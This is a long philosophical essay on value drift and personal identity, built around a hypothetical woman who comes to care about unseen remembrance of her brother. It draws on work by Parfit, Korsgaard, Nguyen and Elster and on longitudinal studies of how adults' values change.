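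Cushman would expect such fictions to be useful on average, but only in the sense of promoting biological fitness, which may not matter much to Ana. They can also inherit errors. The Fijian taboo extends to some harmless relatives of the toxic species, and a woman who reasons from it may come to fear those too. Similarly, a custom of tending graves might be useful because neighbours see one another keep it and learn whom to trust. Candles that nobody sees would not have this benefit, so a desire that people light them might extend the custom to cases where it does no good.

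In commentaries on the article, other psychologists have questioned the theory and the evidence. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalisation sometimes leads to better decisions by making our beliefs *less* accurate. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts that rationalisation is as well documented as Cushman assumes.

If Cushman is right, though, people's models of themselves have a weakness. People tend to explain everything they do by beliefs and desires, even when the cause was habit or custom. Our comparison of W with E made this mistake too. Suppose we add a third model, on which Ana takes Ben's shift because she has always done favours for him, and give each model a probability of one third. If she would take the shift with probability 0.5 on the new model, then the probability of W rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.57. It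 reached 0.89 before partly because we had left out a plausible alternative.

### What is left for the model to be wrong about?

Some beliefs bring about what they describe, unlike the shopkeeper's curve, which can't make anyone buy an umbrella. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing. Ana's belief about herself may work in a similar way. Because she thinks she cares about honouring the dead, she tends graves, takes Ben's shift and thinks about the candle every spring. After ten years of this, she may have come to care about honouring the dead, even though her belief was false when she formed it.

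In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, experimenters falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later. If they also concluded that they disliked egg salad, that conclusion was becoming true, even though their belief about their childhood was still false.

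The main objection to describing Ana's change as over-fitting is that she acts on her self-model and endorses it when she thinks it over. If caring about something consists in being disposed to act, feel and judge in certain ways, then by now she cares about the candle, and it is hard to see what she is still wrong about. David Velleman has defended a general view of this kind. Daniel Dennett had suggested that the self is a fictional character in a story our brains make up. Velleman agreed that we invent ourselves, but argued that we also act out the story to make sense to ourselves, so much of it becomes true.

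Richard Moran would object to treating Ana's self-model as a theory. When someone asks whether she cares about the candle, she can consider whether it is worth caring about instead of consulting her past. Her answer is then more like a decision than a prediction. Over-fitting leads to false predictions, but it makes little sense to call a decision over-fitted.

Those who still want to call the change over-fitting can point out that Ana's model was false when she adopted it at 35, although it may be true at 45. Similarly, if a rumour on Monday makes a bank fail on Friday, the bank was still sound on Monday. If the model has become true, the cousin is right about Ana at 35 but no longer right about her at 45. Between those ages, her fundamental preferences really changed, partly because she was mistaken about them.

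Ana's model of herself could also be wrong now, because acting on a belief about oneself may change some dispositions and not others. She has practised clearing graves, which she can see afterwards, and doing small favours for Ben. Suppose that one year the only way she could make Ben more likely to light the candle was to secretly give up her holiday, and she refused without regret. Her refusal alone wouldn't show that her model is wrong, because everyone limits what they will give up for something they value. We should compare the candle with something she would observe. If she would give up the same holiday to get a phone call from Ben on the anniversary, but not to make the unseen candle equally likely, then E describes her better than W does, whatever she endorses.

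We also have some evidence that a false self-model doesn't simply take over. A week after Strandberg and colleagues' participants had accepted an altered answer, more than half of their answers were back on the side of the scale where they had started. Their original attitudes had apparently survived, so the altered answers had misdescribed them. Acting on a belief for twenty years might have a much larger effect than spending a few minutes with a form, but nobody has tested this.

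It also matters why Ana endorses her model. She may care about the candle because she believes she always has and wants to stay true to that past self. Her preference for the candle would then be derived, and would rest on a false belief about her past. We could test this by showing her a diary entry from when she was 35: "If they don't tell me, what use is it to me?" If she lost interest in the candle after reading it, she never valued it for its own sake. But by now she may have other reasons to care, including some she first thought of while defending a mistaken idea of herself. If she reads the entry, winces, and takes Ben's shift again the next spring, she used to be wrong about what she valued and probably no longer is.

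## Change as value drift

Suppose Ana and her cousin now agree that at 25 Ana was indifferent to candles she would never hear about, and that at 45 she wants Ben to light one. Her fundamental preferences have therefore changed, and her cousin says she has drifted. That is true only if the younger Ana also had no reason, by her own standards, to accept the change.

Many people use the term more loosely. *Value Drift*, an introductory page on the online forum LessWrong, applies it to changes in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. These changes are often unintended, and the page mentions personal growth as one cause. Almost every adult has drifted in that sense, so the cousin would be saying very little about Ana.

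### Changes that only look like drift

People can start to behave differently without any change in their values. Someone who stops giving to charity may have taken a lower-paid job at a charity, or may always have planned to do most of her giving while she was young. If Ana moved abroad and stopped clearing the neighbouring grave, her cousin couldn't infer that she no longer cared about it.

Weakness of will is different again. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) describes playing a computer game the night before work, planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play look very attractive and ten minutes' less sleep hardly seems to matter, so he plays until 12:10. The same reasoning keeps him playing until 12:20, and eventually until sunrise. Alexander compares this with a gradual change of values, because he keeps revising his plan. But the next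 evening he would again plan to stop at midnight, whereas someone whose values had changed would no longer see why he should.

Learning is harder to tell apart from drift, because choices depend on both beliefs and values. Suppose that at 44 Ana leaves the rota alone on the anniversary, and at 45 she takes Ben's shift, giving up something she values at 1. The benefit to her is the increase in the chance that Ben lights the candle, multiplied by how much she values his lighting it. She may have valued it at 4 all along, but used to think that a free evening would raise the chance by 10 percentage points and now think it would raise it by 50. Or she may always have thought it would raise the chance by 50 points, while the value she places on the candle rose from 0.8 to 4. In both cases the benefit rises from 0.4 to 2, so nobody could tell from the rota which had happened. We would need a choice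 in which her beliefs made no difference. If she could have made certain at 44 that Ben lit a candle he would otherwise have forgotten, she would have given up as much as 4 for it in the first case, and at most 0.8 in the second.

### Would the earlier self object?

The simplest test for drift is whether the earlier self would have rejected the change. If we consult only Ana's preferences at 25, she would have rejected it, since she would have considered an evening's work for a candle nobody would see a small waste. But nearly any change in a person's values would count as drift on this version of the test, because her later self will spend time or money on things that mattered less to her earlier self.

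So the earlier self's views about how a person should change her mind must also count. At 25, Ana may have thought that people learn what matters from losing someone, and that she ought to take such lessons seriously. If she came to care about the candle in this way, she has grown rather than drifted, even though the result would have surprised her at 25.

The earlier self's standards may be poor. A proud bigot might regard tolerance as weakness and think that no argument should talk him into it. If a friend talks him into it anyway, he has drifted by his former standards, but most of us would be glad. A woman who trusts her guru completely, by contrast, would accept in advance whatever he taught her to want, so by her standards no change he teaches her could count as drift. We could ask what the bigot and the disciple would have accepted with better information, but that requires a theory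 of idealised preferences, which has its own difficulties.

### Causes and reasons

Another test looks at how the change came about. If a head injury or a drug makes someone indifferent to her friends, it has given her no reason to be indifferent. Habituation can have much the same effect. A woman who moves to a rich city is angry at first to see people sleeping in doorways beside expensive restaurants. After five years she hardly reacts, although she hasn't learned anything that makes it less unfair. (If this worries her, she presumably still values fairness, and has lost the feeling that used to remind her of it.)

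However, every value has causes, including the ones we would most want to keep. Ana's parents taught her to be kind before she could understand a reason for it. People are also good at finding reasons afterwards, as Cushman's theory of rationalisation implies, so being able to defend a new value doesn't show that a reason led to it.

A better question is whether the process would have produced the new value even if there were no good reason to hold it. People get used to injustice the way they get used to traffic noise, so the city dweller's calm is no evidence that the inequality is acceptable. But if her brother's letters made Ana care about unseen kindness, her change depended on something relevant, because letters full of petty grievances probably wouldn't have had the same effect. Ana and her cousin may still disagree about what is relevant.

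### Small steps

Alexander's better-known example concerns Mahatma Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same sum to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could save lives by giving the money to charity and would still be about as peaceful as anyone alive.

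Alexander then supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version 5% more murderous than himself, but no worse. The original Gandhi takes five pills and means to stop at 95% of his reluctance. But the 95% Gandhi makes the next decision, and he is comfortable with 90%. After twenty rounds of five pills, Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance left. Alexander suggests that the original Gandhi should bind himself in advance to stop at 95%.

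The example shows a gap in the first test. Each Gandhi accepts the next one, but the original would have been horrified by the last, so whether the change counts as drift depends on which earlier self we ask. The same could be true of Ana. At 25 she might have been happy about the woman she would be at 35, and at 35 about the woman she would be at 45, although at 25 she had no reason to welcome the woman of 45.

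Gandhi knows exactly what each pill does and finds each step too small to object to, but other people don't notice the steps. In her essay *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit contrasts three ways people's lives are transformed. Those who opt make a large decision knowingly, and converts change suddenly. Those who drift make a series of ordinary small choices and see only in retrospect how far they have gone. Somebody might take a temporary job, stay for a promotion, buy a house nearby, and realise at 50 that she has become a company woman.

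Small steps explain why nobody objected, but they don't by themselves make a change suspect. People also become wiser, or learn French, too gradually to notice. And a large, sudden change can be drift if a drug causes it.

| Change | Would the earlier self object? | Causes rather than reasons? | Small steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi takes a hundred pills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A head injury makes a miser as generous as he had always wished to be | No | Yes | No |
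| An argument wins over the proud bigot in one evening | Yes | No | No |
| A student gradually comes to love the music she set out to love | No | Partly | Yes |

The tests give the same result for Gandhi, which may be why the example is so persuasive, but they give different results in the other cases. I would give the first test the most weight, provided we include the earlier self's views about how to change, because the other two mainly help us guess what she would have said. It would be odd to say that the miser had drifted, since he got what he wanted, though by a strange route.

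### The approval of the later self

A person who has changed usually approves of the result. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy and seems to have approved of his new preferences. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how we could assess whether he chose rightly: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

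His happiness can't settle the matter, because the last Gandhi would also be content with himself. His earlier dread can't settle it either, because he may have been wrong about what it is like to be a dull father. If he expected to be miserable, for instance, his earlier self had a reason to accept the change and didn't know it. But he may have predicted everything correctly, including the happiness, and still not wanted to be that sort of man. In that case he has drifted by his earlier standards, though he is no worse for it by his present ones.

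"Drift" describes how a change looks from the earlier standpoint, so it doesn't follow that the later self should regret the change. If Ana has drifted, she can admit it and still clear the grave next spring.

### Wanting what one can get

Some changes in what people want are suspicious even when they are comfortable. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable. Its subject is adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what is available. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but Elster was more interested in people who stop wanting them. He distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option comes back, whereas people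 don't usually unlearn what experience has taught them.

Someone who has been disappointed can avoid further disappointment by valuing what she will never observe. Friends called Ana often in the first year after the funeral. Suppose that by the time she was 30, hardly anyone did. If she then came to care about remembrance she would never hear of, nobody could let her down again, because she would notice if the phone didn't ring but could always imagine that someone had lit a candle.

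If Ana's friends began to ring again every year and she lost interest in the candle, her concern was probably adaptive. We can also check whether she now thinks less of phone calls, as the fox runs down the grapes he can't have. She still values the kindnesses she can see as much as she did at 25, which counts somewhat against an adaptive explanation, though she may have found a consolation without denying her loss.

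Adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg is right to stop longing for marathons. Elster's idea has mattered most in arguments about poverty and oppression, where people's contentment may show only that they have given up hope of anything better, and where somebody could still change their situation. But nobody can bring Ana's brother back. If at 25 she would have been grateful for any honest way to live with that, an adaptive preference would not count as drift. But she might have objected to one that depended on telling herself that Ben must be lighting the candle.

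### Wanting what one can count

Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes an almost opposite kind of change. John and Shelley went on a long European holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives, who had looked forward to operas, museums and slow dinners with them. John and Shelley wore FitBits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. They also cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

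Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. She finds an explicit and usually simpler version of them in her surroundings, often a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in some part of her life. Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how applicants choose American law schools. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal career, because schools specialised in different things, such as research or serving local communities. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself.

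A person can use a score without being captured by it. A woman who counts her steps to get healthier, and stops counting when her knees hurt, still controls how she uses the number. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values in the old words but judge success by the score. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about understanding but judge each of her papers by its citations.

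Ana could be captured in this way. If her brother's online memorial page showed how many visitors had clicked on a virtual candle, she might look at the total each year and feel that people had remembered him well or badly. She would still say she wanted people to remember him, but the total would not include Ben's real candle.

Nguyen counts a change as capture even when someone chooses it. People buy step counters because they expect the numbers to motivate them. Such a buyer had her own reasons to accept the change, so capture need not be drift. But she may have accepted only a little encouragement to walk, not the loss of the opera.

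Nguyen argues that capture is bad because the person stops adjusting her values to fit her own life. He relies on Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out a goal and learn from living with it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of getting up harder and harder climbs, and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to move delicately on them, and he came home rested and happy. A ready-made score doesn't change when the person following it feels bored or full of dread.

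### Does the direction matter?

Value capture narrows people's concerns to what someone can measure, but Ana's concern has widened to include something that nobody will record. A score couldn't have led her to care about Ben's candle, because a candle that nobody reports can't affect a score. The change in her concern is therefore some evidence against capture by numbers, and against simpler accounts on which people come to want whatever brings them visible rewards.

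But a person can also adopt a wide value ready-made. Nguyen's definition of value capture doesn't require a number, so a religious group with the slogan "no one is forgotten" could capture Ana. She would adopt the slogan whole, let it govern every decision about the dead, and never ask whether it suited her. Through Millgram's kind of learning, she can find out whether the concern suits her by noticing whether caring about unseen remembrance leaves her calm or exhausted, but she can't find out whether the candle is worth caring about. And a concern she had adopted to escape disappointment would probably feel very comfortable.

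Direction matters more to what the earlier self loses. At 45 Ana still cares about everything she cared about at 25, and the new concern takes up one evening a year and some raking. John and Shelley gave up dinners with an old friend. The younger Ana would have had much less to complain about than their younger selves, but a small loss that she had no reason to accept is still drift. Widening can also cause larger losses, since someone whose concern extends to every stranger in need may have little time left for her friends.

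### Should people resist drift?

People who guard against drift usually start from what they value now. Someone who cares about the poor wants them to get help in twenty years as well as today, and she can't rely on her later self to provide it if she has stopped caring by then. If she is 25 and plans to give away most of her money at 45, she should consider whether she will still want to. The question comes up often in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

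Others think people should let their values drift. They point out that our present values came from circumstances that could easily have been different, and that values suited to those circumstances may not suit new ones. In their view, someone who clings to her current values is mostly attached to what is familiar and afraid of change. If she really cares about helping people, she will keep choosing to help them for as long as it makes sense.

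The argument from circumstances would count against protecting any value, including a willingness to adapt, because every value has a history that could have gone otherwise. Those who favour drift sometimes answer that they are only describing how minds work, not telling anyone what to do. But then they have given those who guard their values no reason to stop. People can also guard a value without fearing change in general, as a woman might who hopes never to become cruel.

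The stronger case against guarding is that it protects mistakes as well as insights. If Ana had resolved at 25 never to care about anything she couldn't see, and had avoided graveyards and old letters to make sure, she would have missed experiences she might have learned from. It seems more sensible to guard against particular influences, such as flattery, habituation and scores, and to remain open to argument and experience. Many people on both sides would probably accept this, though one side tends to think of drift as the slow loss of a youthful ideal and the other as growing up.

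Some people also object to the word "drift". Effective altruists often say that a member has drifted when she becomes less altruistic, but hardly ever when she becomes more altruistic or exchanges one selfish aim for another. In their defence, most of these conversations take place among people who already want to help others and worry about losing that wish. But "drift" suggests that the person was not in control, and the label may make members wary of reconsidering their values. Some have proposed "value shift" or "value change" as neutral terms.

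Experiments on the "true self" suggest that the bias is general, since people tend to see someone's real nature in the changes they approve of. Ana's relatives say she has grown because she cares more about her brother's memory, but they would probably say she had drifted if she had become indifferent to it. Her cousin can check her own use of "drift" by imagining the reverse change with the same history. If she would say that Ana had drifted if twenty years of habit and aging had made her indifferent, she needs a further reason to call the actual change anything else.

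### How much values change

It would also help to know how often adults' values change. Most psychologists who study this use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence (caring about the people close to you), security and power. Few have followed the same people for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* mentions only two earlier projects that did so over a large part of adult life.

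In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each person, they correlated how nine values ranked in importance in 2008 with how they ranked in 2020. A correlation of 1 meant the ranking had not changed, and 0 meant the two rankings were unrelated. The average was 0.61, and the middle half of the sample fell between 0.47 and 0.84. Millennials, the youngest group, were the least stable, with an average of 0.48, and Baby-boomers were the most stable, with 0.64.

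Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the people who cared more than others about a given value in 2008 still did so twelve years later. The average correlation was only 0.44. For benevolence, the value closest to Ana's concern, it was 0.45 in the whole sample and 0.25 among Millennials.

These figures make people look more changeable than they are. The average correlation between successive surveys, which were one to three years apart, was only 0.53. If the shortfall from 1 had come entirely from lasting changes at a steady rate, six such intervals would have reduced the correlation to 0.53⁶, or about 0.02, instead of the observed 0.44. Most of the early shortfall must therefore come from careless answers, passing moods and the like. If we treat all of it as noise, the correlation over twelve years rises to 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83. That is an upper limit, since people's values presumably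 change a little between surveys.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that average values in two German panels kept changing until about age 40. The first panel followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when their average age was 28, to 2017. The second was a representative sample of 19,566 people, with data from 1990 to 2016. In both, people came to care more about security, tradition and other people's welfare, and less about success and power. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports broadly similar differences between younger and older adults, but these were different people, so generational differences may explain part of the pattern.

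The larger German panel's questionnaire wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so Smallenbroek and colleagues used the importance of having children and a happy partnership to measure conservation, the group of values that covers security and tradition. People are likely to care more about children at 35 than at 21, even if they haven't become more traditional in any other way.

Ana's change took place between 25 and 45, largely in the period when values seem to change most, so we should not be surprised if it was real. But she could have gone from caring only about seen kindness to caring about unseen kindness without changing her benevolence score, because the questionnaires don't distinguish between the two. They also don't record whether people had reasons to change, so we can't use the results to estimate how much of the change in people's values is drift.

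### The end-of-history illusion

At 25, Ana probably didn't expect her values to change much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate how important ten of Schwartz's values were to them. Some also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give in ten years. The researchers compared the forecasts of people of a given age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both concerned the same decade of life. The forecasters expected less change than the older people remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants, but it appeared even in those over 50.

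Quoidbach and colleagues found similar gaps for personality (7,519 people) and for preferences such as favourite music (7,130 people). They concluded that people of all ages think they have finally become who they will always be.

To check whether the older people had remembered more change than there had been, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They measured change with a correlation that is lower when people change more. It was 0.52 for the change in that survey, 0.51 for the change their own participants remembered, and 0.65 for the change participants predicted. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers made no such check for values, although the gap between remembered and predicted change was much larger for values than for personality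 (regression coefficients of 0.46 and 0.14).

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complains that nobody followed the forecasters to see whether they were wrong, and that the American survey used a different personality test. He also repeats the objection that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. A woman might rate tradition at 4 on a seven-point scale and think she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or at 6 in ten years. Her best single forecast is 4, which the researchers would score as a prediction of no change, although she is sure that her rating will move by 2 points.

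Berreby reports in Big Think that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about the study of preferences. Participants said whether each of five things, such as their favourite food and their best friend, would be the same in ten years. If each has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to every question, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Someone who answers "the same" five times may be fully aware that at least one will probably change.

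Quoidbach and colleagues partly met the objection by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten. The predicted change was still smaller than the reported change. So the gap is probably not just a product of the scoring, but we don't know how large it is for values. In a further study of 170 people, some said what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and others what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago that week. The first group offered 61% more. Jarrett replies that the second group knew what their old favourites had done since.

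If the illusion is real, Ana's remark at 25 that unseen kindness made no difference to her could have been accurate at the time but a poor guide to what she would value later. She should also be careful at 45, when she may well feel that her view is final.

### People who leave a movement

Effective altruists have tried to measure drift more directly by counting the people who leave. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who had founded charities within the movement, considered 38 people he had known in it five years earlier and roughly estimated that more than half had drifted away. Those who had originally devoted more of their time or money to it were more likely to have stayed. The sample included only his acquaintances, and he judged for himself who still counted as involved.

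Members with friends or colleagues in the movement also seem less likely to leave. That may be because their friends keep them committed, or because people who are well suited to the movement make more friends there.

A person can leave a community without losing a value. A former member may have joined a group devoted to a single cause, or have family troubles that leave her no time. Some members came mainly for the company and had little altruism to lose. Others may change their conduct because generosity no longer earns them the approval it used to, while their values stay the same. A stricter measure counts someone as having dropped out only if she has also given up the kind of work that members consider especially useful, but she may have done so because she came to doubt that it works.

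Movements change as well. In the years after Savoie's count, many effective altruists turned from global poverty towards the distant future and riskier projects. Before much of that had happened, a couple of members told an interviewer that they might leave if the movement's own values drifted. Someone who left for that reason would appear in the figures as a case of value drift, even though she left to keep acting on the values she joined with.

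## Does a person survive a change in her values?

When someone gives up a cause she used to live for, her old friends may say she is not the person they knew. They usually mean only that she has changed a great deal, but some philosophers think that if a person's values change enough, the remark may be closer to being literally true.

### Links and chains

Parfit distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and a person at another. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links. Ana at 45 has such a link with Ana at 25 if she remembers something that happened to her then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief or desire she had then. Connectedness comes in degrees, depending on how many links there are. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number that hold each day in the lives of nearly all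 actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A person can be fully continuous with an earlier self to whom she has few direct links. Suppose that Ana at 25 had 1,000 memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and that each year she lost a tenth of those that remained. After twenty years she would have about 122 left (1,000 × 0.9²⁰). Yet from each day to the next she would keep more than 99.9% of those she still had, and these overlapping daily links would make her continuous with her 25-year-old self.

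If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, so identity can't consist in it. Continuity does carry over. On a psychological account of identity, then, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she is continuous with her, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else has an equal claim. Ana easily meets these conditions, as does nearly everyone whose values have changed in the ordinary course of life.

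Parfit thinks we learn less from this than we seem to. He compares a person with a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule determines whether this is the old club, the question has no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts about who met and when. Parfit thinks that a person's existence also consists in more particular facts about a brain, a body and a series of connected events. We should therefore ask which of these relations matter to us.

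Psychological continuity alone would not satisfy most people. Suppose you learned that in two days you would remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. The chain of memory would be unbroken, since you would still remember tomorrow, but you would probably be appalled. Parfit says that most of us would also regret ceasing to love the people we love, or losing our strongest aims, however smoothly these changes happened.

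Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argues that when an important relation holds to a lesser degree, it isn't irrational to think it less important. So Ana at 25 could reasonably care less about herself at 65 than about herself at 30, if she expects to have fewer links with herself at 65. One might object that all of her future is equally *hers*. Parfit replies that the birds outside his window are, in the literal sense, just as much his relatives as his children are, but he may still leave more of his money to his children.

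Parfit doesn't think that losing a psychological connection is always bad. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his memories of a wretched life, he might be delighted. But suppose that only socialism and Wagner gave his life meaning, and he was about to merge with a Conservative who hated Wagner. The resulting person would be "a tone-deaf floating voter", and Parfit might think this nearly as bad as dying.

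On this account, adding a value is very different from replacing one. Suppose Ana had ten values at 25, and at 45 has the same ten and one more. The new value doesn't link her to her past, but all ten earlier links remain. If she had exchanged one value for another, only nine would remain. Ana does lose her old opinion that unseen kindness made no difference, and a new concern can take attention away from the others. But she still cares about everything she cared about at 25.

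### The young Russian

Parfit's best-known example of replacement is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from her promise.

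Normally the middle-aged Russian could release his wife from her promise, just as you can release a friend from a promise she made to you. There are exceptions when something clouds your judgement, as when Odysseus begged his crew to untie him so that he could follow the Sirens, but the Russian is lucid. He once told his wife to ignore any later change of mind, but that doesn't stop him from releasing her now. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard all later orders, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

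So if the wife is right to think that he can't release her, it must be because he is not, in the relevant sense, the one she promised. We can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. Only the self who received a promise can release someone from it.
2. The wife made her promise to the young man, whose ideals were essential to him.
3. The middle-aged man has lost those ideals, so he is at most a later self of the young man.
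4. So the middle-aged man can't release her.

She is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children. Parfit says it would be natural for her to see things this way, and that it would express what she feels, because she loves the young man she married and not the cynic he became. He doesn't say she must see it this way, since there are no fixed rules about when a new self begins.

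The third step is the weakest. Parfit admits that we should speak of successive selves only when there is a sharp break, and of degrees of connection when the links weaken gradually. The Russian expected his ideals to fade over the years, so there may have been no point at which the young man ceased to exist. The wife, who made the promise, has presumably changed too, and Parfit thinks that weaker links to an earlier self can also reduce a promiser's obligations.

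The argument also undermines the young man's own plan. If his later self is enough like another person to have no say over the promise, it is odd that the young man may give away land that only the later self will inherit. A defender could answer that ownership depends on identity, and the two selves are still one man. But then the defender needs to explain why the power to release people from promises doesn't depend on identity as well.

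Ana's case is different. Suppose that when she was 25, a friend promised to ring her on every anniversary, even if Ana later asked her not to. At 45, Ana tells her there is no need to call. Hardly anyone would think the friend still owed the call to a young woman who no longer exists.

### Agents, stories and projects

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, but she thinks we still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one person. Even at a single moment, a person has conflicting desires and only one body to act with. After surgery had separated the two halves of his brain, one man tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. To act, we have to settle such conflicts, and when we decide, we think of ourselves as choosing among our desires rather than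 waiting to see which wins.

Most of what we choose also takes time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship for an instant, so anyone who chooses one already thinks of herself as someone who will carry on with it. Korsgaard concludes that you are one continuing person "because you have one life to lead", not the other way round. Parfit compares people with nations, but Korsgaard prefers to compare them with states, which exist because a group of people has adopted a way of deciding together.

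Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, objects that having friends and projects doesn't unite a whole life, since a friendship may last some months and a rewarding project a few weeks. Anomaly also defends Parfit against Korsgaard's complaint that he derives what we ought to care about from mere facts about identity. Parfit assumes that people already have reasons to care about their own good, and then asks how far into the future those reasons extend.

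Korsgaard's more useful idea here is that some links count for more than others. A belief that someone has thought through and accepted is more her own than one she has held unexamined since childhood. She can change drastically and still be the same person if she brought the change about or is responsible for how she reacted. Korsgaard suspects that in stories about mad surgeons who alter people's characters, we feel the victim has gone because somebody else made the change. A coward who chose an operation to make her brave would be a different case. Korsgaard leaves open what to say when a tragedy changes someone.

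She doesn't discuss the Russian, but her comparison with states suggests an answer. A government can release another country from a promise made to its predecessor, even if it disagrees with that predecessor about everything. If the Russian came to think that small farms would leave the peasants hungry, he has changed his own mind and can cancel the promise made to him earlier. It is less clear that he can if rich friends and good dinners wore away his ideals without his noticing. So whether he can cancel the promise would depend on much the same facts as whether his values have drifted.

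In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman separates the question of whether someone at one time is the same person as someone at another from the question of which actions, experiences and traits are truly a person's own. She thinks philosophers have wrongly concentrated on the first. On the second, she argues that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. They needn't tell the story aloud, but they must be able to explain parts of it when someone asks, and it must broadly fit the facts.

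Ana's change makes a good story on this view, as long as she doesn't claim that she cared about the candle all along. But the Russian's change makes a good story too. He can say that he was young and knew nothing about farming, although his younger self would have called it a story of corruption. In a 2001 paper, Schechtman added a further condition. She compared two staid matrons who had both been wild in their youth. One remembers her parties fondly and can still feel their pull, while the other is merely mortified. Schechtman thought that the first had kept something important to survival, which she called empathic access, and that the second had lost it. By this standard, the Russian survives if the old ideals can still stir him, even if he no longer acts on them. Ana easily meets this standard because she still enjoys being thanked and visited.

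Bernard Williams asked what gives a person a reason to go on living. She has some desires only on the assumption that she will be alive, such as a desire for a warm room in her old age. Others help determine whether she wants to be alive at all, and Williams called these categorical desires. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he called the commitments that give someone's life much of its meaning "ground projects". Korsgaard notes in discussing Williams that we can't say people take up such projects because they expect to live long, since the projects give them their reasons to live long.

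Williams can therefore separate two questions that the Russian runs together. The middle-aged landowner may be the same man as the young socialist, yet the young socialist may have little reason of his own to look forward to becoming him. The young Ana does not lack such reasons, because her friendships continue. Oddly, though, her new value adds little to her reasons for living, since Ben will light his candle whether or not she is alive. The neighbouring grave does give her a reason to live, because it depends on her care, and perhaps the clinic's rota does too.

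| | Values widen, as Ana's do | Values replace one another, as the Russian's do |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Nearly all the old links remain | Continuity holds, but with fewer links, so we may speak of a later self |
| Korsgaard | The same agent, if she made the change her own | The same agent, if he changed his own mind |
| Schechtman | The old concerns still move her | Depends on whether the old ideals can still move him |
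| Williams | Her younger self's reasons to go on remain | The same man, but his younger self may have little to look forward to |

### What people say about Jim

Psychologists have asked which changes make people say that somebody is no longer the same person. In the first experiment in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, Jim recovers completely or loses one ability. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that he was still Jim. In the second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed one of 62 traits, and said how much each pill would change a person.

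| What the person loses | After surgery (1 = still Jim, 7 = not Jim) | After a pill (0% = the same, 100% = completely different) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conscience or moral traits | 4.8 | 61% |
| Other personality traits | not tested | 52% |
| Desires | 3.7 | 40% |
| Memories (in Jim's case, those of his own life) | 3.7 | 39% |
| Recognition of objects, or perception | 2.7 | 38% |
| Nothing | 2.3 | not tested |

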